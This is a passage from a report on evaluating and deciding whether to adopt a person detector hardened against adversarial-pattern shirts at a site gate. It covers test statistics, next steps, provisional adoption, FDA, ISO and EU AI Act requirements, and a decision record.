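| Check | Result | 95% interval | Illustrative limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual drop, old shirts | 10 points | 3 to 17 | 15 points | Undecided |
| Residual drop, strongest new shirt | 33 points | 23 to 43 | 15 points | Fails |
| Clean loss | 2 points | −2 to 6 | 3 points | Undecided |
| False alarms per hour | 1.75 | 1.3 to 2.4 | 2.5 | Passes |
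| Slowest frame | 95 ms | not calculated | 100 ms | Passes |

(The interval for false alarms assumes that they occur independently. A flapping tarpaulin that sets off ten in a row would make it wider.)

For the old shirts, the measured drop is within the limit but its interval extends past it, so the operator needs more scenes. If the estimate stayed at 10 points, about 85 scenes would bring the upper end of the interval down to 15, and 100 would leave a small margin. But the estimate will probably change, so even if the true drop is 10 points, a test with 100 scenes has only a slightly better than even chance of passing. For an 80% chance, the operator would need about 175. The operator should choose the number of scenes before filming and analyse the results once, because someone who adds scenes until the interval fits will eventually approve a detector that should fail.

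If the estimate holds, measuring the clean loss would take about 700 scenes with ten people each. Staging that many would be impractical, but it isn't necessary because the gate camera records people in ordinary clothes every day. People who arrive separately also give more information than people in a group. If their results were fully independent, about 1,900 appearances would be enough, compared with 7,000 in the staged scenes.

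Checking the footage takes less work than you might expect from these numbers. The detectors disagreed on only about 5% of the people in the first test, so a reviewer could look only at the boxes that one detector drew and the other didn't. The reviewer could then estimate from a small sample how many people both detectors missed.

Testing the new shirts in more scenes would only confirm the failure more precisely, because the whole interval lies above the 15-point limit. To bring the measured drop down to the limit, the changed detector would have to find 320 of the 400 wearers, 72 more than it does now. It would have to find still more to bring the whole interval within the limit.

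Because of this failure, the operator can't adopt this version under the rule and shouldn't spend money on 100 more scenes with old shirts, since the results couldn't change that decision. The supplier has to repair the countermeasure first, and the repaired version will need its own tests.

The results also suggest that the supplier needs a patch finder that better distinguishes attacks from ordinary clothes. The most damaging pattern was the one made to escape the patch finder, so the patch finder overlooks some attacks. But most of the remaining misses with old shirts came from its reaction to busy patterns, which suggests that it also blanks out people unnecessarily. Making it more sensitive would probably catch more attacks but blank out more people unnecessarily, and making it less sensitive would do the opposite.

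### Matching the next step to the failure

Further verification can easily become a habit of repeating the same test, so the operator should choose the next step based on why the detector didn't pass.

| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| The estimate is within the limit, but the interval crosses it | Test more scenes, with the number fixed in advance |
| The search for new patterns fails its technical checks | Repair the search and attack again |
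| The whole interval for a residual drop lies above the limit | Have the supplier repair the countermeasure, then retest everything |
| Clean loss, false alarms or delay exceed the limit | Have the supplier change the settings, the model or the hardware, then retest everything |
| The failures occur under one identifiable condition | Consider a narrower use |
| The countermeasure doesn't improve detection under attack | Reject it |

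Stronger attacks wouldn't change the decision at the gate, because another month of searching for patterns could only make a failed result worse. At most, the search might help the supplier find the weakness.

Narrower use means adopting the changed detector only under the conditions in which it passed. Betschinske and colleagues list functional restrictions among the remedies in ISO 21448. Suppose the changed detector finds 170 of 200 people (85%) in the strongest new shirts by day but only 78 of 200 (39%) under floodlights. If the original detector finds 95% of people in clean scenes at both times, the residual drop by day is 10 points. The operator might then use the changed detector by day and post a guard at the gate by night.

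The operator would have to confirm this with new daytime scenes, because the first 20 give an interval of about 0 to 20 points and the operator noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. Unlike fog, which impairs a car's camera by chance, an intruder can choose to arrive after dark. A restriction therefore helps only if something else protects the site under the excluded conditions.

Rejection is the right choice when a countermeasure has no measurable benefit, when each repair makes one check pass and another fail, or when a competing product does better in the same tests. Deciding in advance how many versions to test, say five, sets the statistical correction for repeated tests and gives the operator a stopping point.

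### Adopting the detector provisionally

Under the rule, the original detector stays in service while the supplier works on a repair, even though its 50-point drop exceeds the 15-point limit by much more than the changed detector's drop does. The rule stops the operator from declaring the problem solved too early, but it can also leave the worse detector at the gate for months. The alternative is provisional adoption, in which the changed detector goes into service for a fixed period even though it hasn't met the limits.

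Whether this would help depends on what intruders wear. When each detector faces the strongest shirt against it, the changed one finds 17 points more of the wearers, but it finds 2 points fewer of the people in ordinary clothes. If a share $s$ of intruders wear adversarial shirts, the changed detector finds more intruders overall when

$$17s > 2(1-s), \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{2}{19} \approx 11\%$$

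If intruders wear only the old shirts, the gain is 40 points and the break-even share falls to 5%. If the true clean loss is 6 points, the upper end of its interval, the break-even share against the strongest shirts rises to 26%. The operator expects one in six intruders (17%) to wear an adversarial shirt, which is between these two break-even shares.

The numbers below are based on the same assumptions as before: five ordinary intruders and one in an adversarial shirt come each year, and patrols catch half of those the camera misses.

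| Undetected intrusions in ten years | Old shirts | Strongest shirt against each detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Changed detector, clean loss of 2 points | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Changed detector, clean loss of 6 points | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Provisional adoption would probably help, but the benefit against intruders who adapt is small, and adoption would do more harm than good if the detector loses more performance on clean footage than estimated. The operator should therefore measure that loss first, using ordinary footage, which is also the remaining test that needs the fewest resources.

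The most serious objection to provisional adoption is how people may react to the new detector. If management believes the problem is solved and cuts patrols until they catch only a quarter of missed intruders, undetected intrusions rise from 3.7 to 5.5, more than with the original detector and full patrols. Temporary arrangements also tend to become permanent, and a supplier whose product is already in use has less reason to improve it. These risks call for strict conditions, and if an organisation is unlikely to keep to those conditions, I would count the risks as reasons not to adopt provisionally at all.

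Whether to adopt the change can depend on which principle for acceptable risk the operator uses. Betschinske and colleagues list several that ISO 21448 allows. One requires a new system to be at least as good as the existing one. The changed detector meets this standard under attack but probably not on clean scenes, so it would probably fail if the operator applied the principle to each risk separately. Another, positive risk balance, requires a system to prevent more harm than it causes, which the changed detector probably does. A third requires the risk to be as low as reasonably possible, and it isn't while the supplier can still make a practical repair. The operator should choose the principle and the limits before seeing the results, so that the results don't influence the choice.

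Running both detectors side by side avoids much of this dilemma. If the system raises an alert whenever either detector finds someone, it finds at least as many people as the original. In the clean scenes, the pair finds 386 of 400 people, compared with 380 for the original alone. With the old shirts, it finds 348, compared with 340 for the changed detector alone.

Running both detectors produces more false alarms and takes more computing. In the invented 24-hour recording, the original detector raises 36 false alarms and the changed one raises 42. If 20 of these are common to both, the pair raises 58, or 2.4 an hour, which is just within the limit. Running one detector after the other on the same computer would take 110 milliseconds per frame on average, so the operator would need a second computer. The pair would still fail the 15-point limit unless the original detector found many of the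 people in new shirts whom the changed one misses.

Any provisional adoption needs an end date, unchanged patrols and a working copy of the original system. The operator should also list the events that reopen the decision early:

- a new pattern goes on sale or turns up near the site
- details of the countermeasure leak
- the supplier updates the detector, or someone replaces the camera
- false alarms exceed 60 a day for a week
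- the patrols or the number of attempted intrusions change

The same events should reopen a final decision to adopt the change. Ordinary monitoring will show a rise in false alarms, but it won't show missed intruders, because a miss produces no alert. To check for misses, the operator can have a colleague walk past the camera in an adversarial shirt every month and see whether the alarm goes off. A few of these tests can't measure the detection rate precisely, but they could expose a serious fault after an update.

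### What regulators and standards ask for

The closest official model for this kind of decision comes from medicine. A manufacturer can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device that uses AI, and can then make those changes without a new application each time. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version of the guidance, from August 2025, has the same three parts.

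The protocol has to contain acceptance criteria. If a change fails them and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't make the change. The manufacturer can retest if an analysis of the cause shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan itself. Similarly, the gate operator could repeat a session if the camera had been out of focus, but not because the result was disappointing.

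One of the FDA's invented examples closely resembles the gate. A manufacturer wants to retrain software that monitors intensive-care patients for signs of instability, so that it raises fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the manufacturer must show that false alarms fall significantly and that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA gives the margin only as the letter z and leaves the manufacturer to propose and justify a number.

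The guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This matters for detectors that receive regular updates. If the operator compared each version only with its predecessor, five updates that each lose 2.5 points on clean scenes would all pass a 3-point limit, but together they would lose 12.5 points.

The comparison with medicine has limits. The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and they concern changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance. In the intensive-care example, no attacker adapts to the new software, so passing a fixed test is stronger evidence there than at the gate.

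ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers the design of thresholds and the re-approval of retrained models. According to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk, so manufacturers have to make a reasoned case for each project. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that an AI system's requirements should draw on, among other things, a safety analysis and weaknesses found in operation.

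*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the standard for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Pai tries to supply this step for aircraft, and the gate operator has to improvise it. ISO considered a second part with general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, but abandoned the proposal in March 2026.

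The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, but it sets no numerical threshold for robustness. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures against adversarial examples, such as shirts with patterns that fool a detector. The instructions for use must also state the system's accuracy, so a supplier whose countermeasure lowers clean detection from 95% to 93% would presumably have to update them. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and hoped to inform the standards and benchmarks that should make them measurable.

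*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late.

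Article 15 may not apply to the gate camera. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists remote biometric identification and safety components of critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A camera that detects people without identifying them doesn't clearly count as remote biometric identification. At a power station, for instance, it might count as a safety component if its supplier intends it to protect people or property from harm. The operator of such a site should get legal advice.

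The timing of a countermeasure could also matter, because a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date generally falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Adding a patch finder and retraining the detector in 2028 might count as such a change, but the same work in early 2027 would come before that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

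### The decision record

The operator should record the decision on a single page, even if the decision is not to adopt the change. Without a record of failed versions, nobody can tell how many attempts came before the one that passed. The entries below assume that the operator runs both detectors side by side while the supplier works on a repair.

| Item | Entry for the invented gate camera |
|---|---|
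| Detectors | Exact versions of the original and the changed detector; first of at most five attempts |
| Test | Number of the test record; 40 scenes, 400 appearances; any departures from the plan |
| Illustrative limits, set before the re-test | Residual drop 15 points; clean loss 3 points; 2.5 false alarms an hour; slowest frame 100 ms |
| Basis for the limits | One intruder a year in an adversarial shirt, five in ordinary clothes; patrols catch half of those missed |
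| Old shirts | Residual drop 10 points (3 to 17): undecided |
| Strongest new shirt | Residual drop 33 points (23 to 43): fails |
| Ordinary use | Clean loss 2 points (−2 to 6): undecided; false alarms and delay pass |
| Decision | Not adopted as a replacement; runs beside the original for six months |
| Conditions | Second computer; patrols unchanged; original able to run alone within an hour |
| Next steps | Supplier repairs the patch finder; operator measures clean loss on ordinary footage; new scenes and new attacks for the next version |
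| Reopen early if | A new pattern appears, the countermeasure leaks, the software or camera changes, false alarms exceed 60 a day for a week, or the patrols change |
| Responsible | Name of the person who decided, date, and any objections from colleagues |
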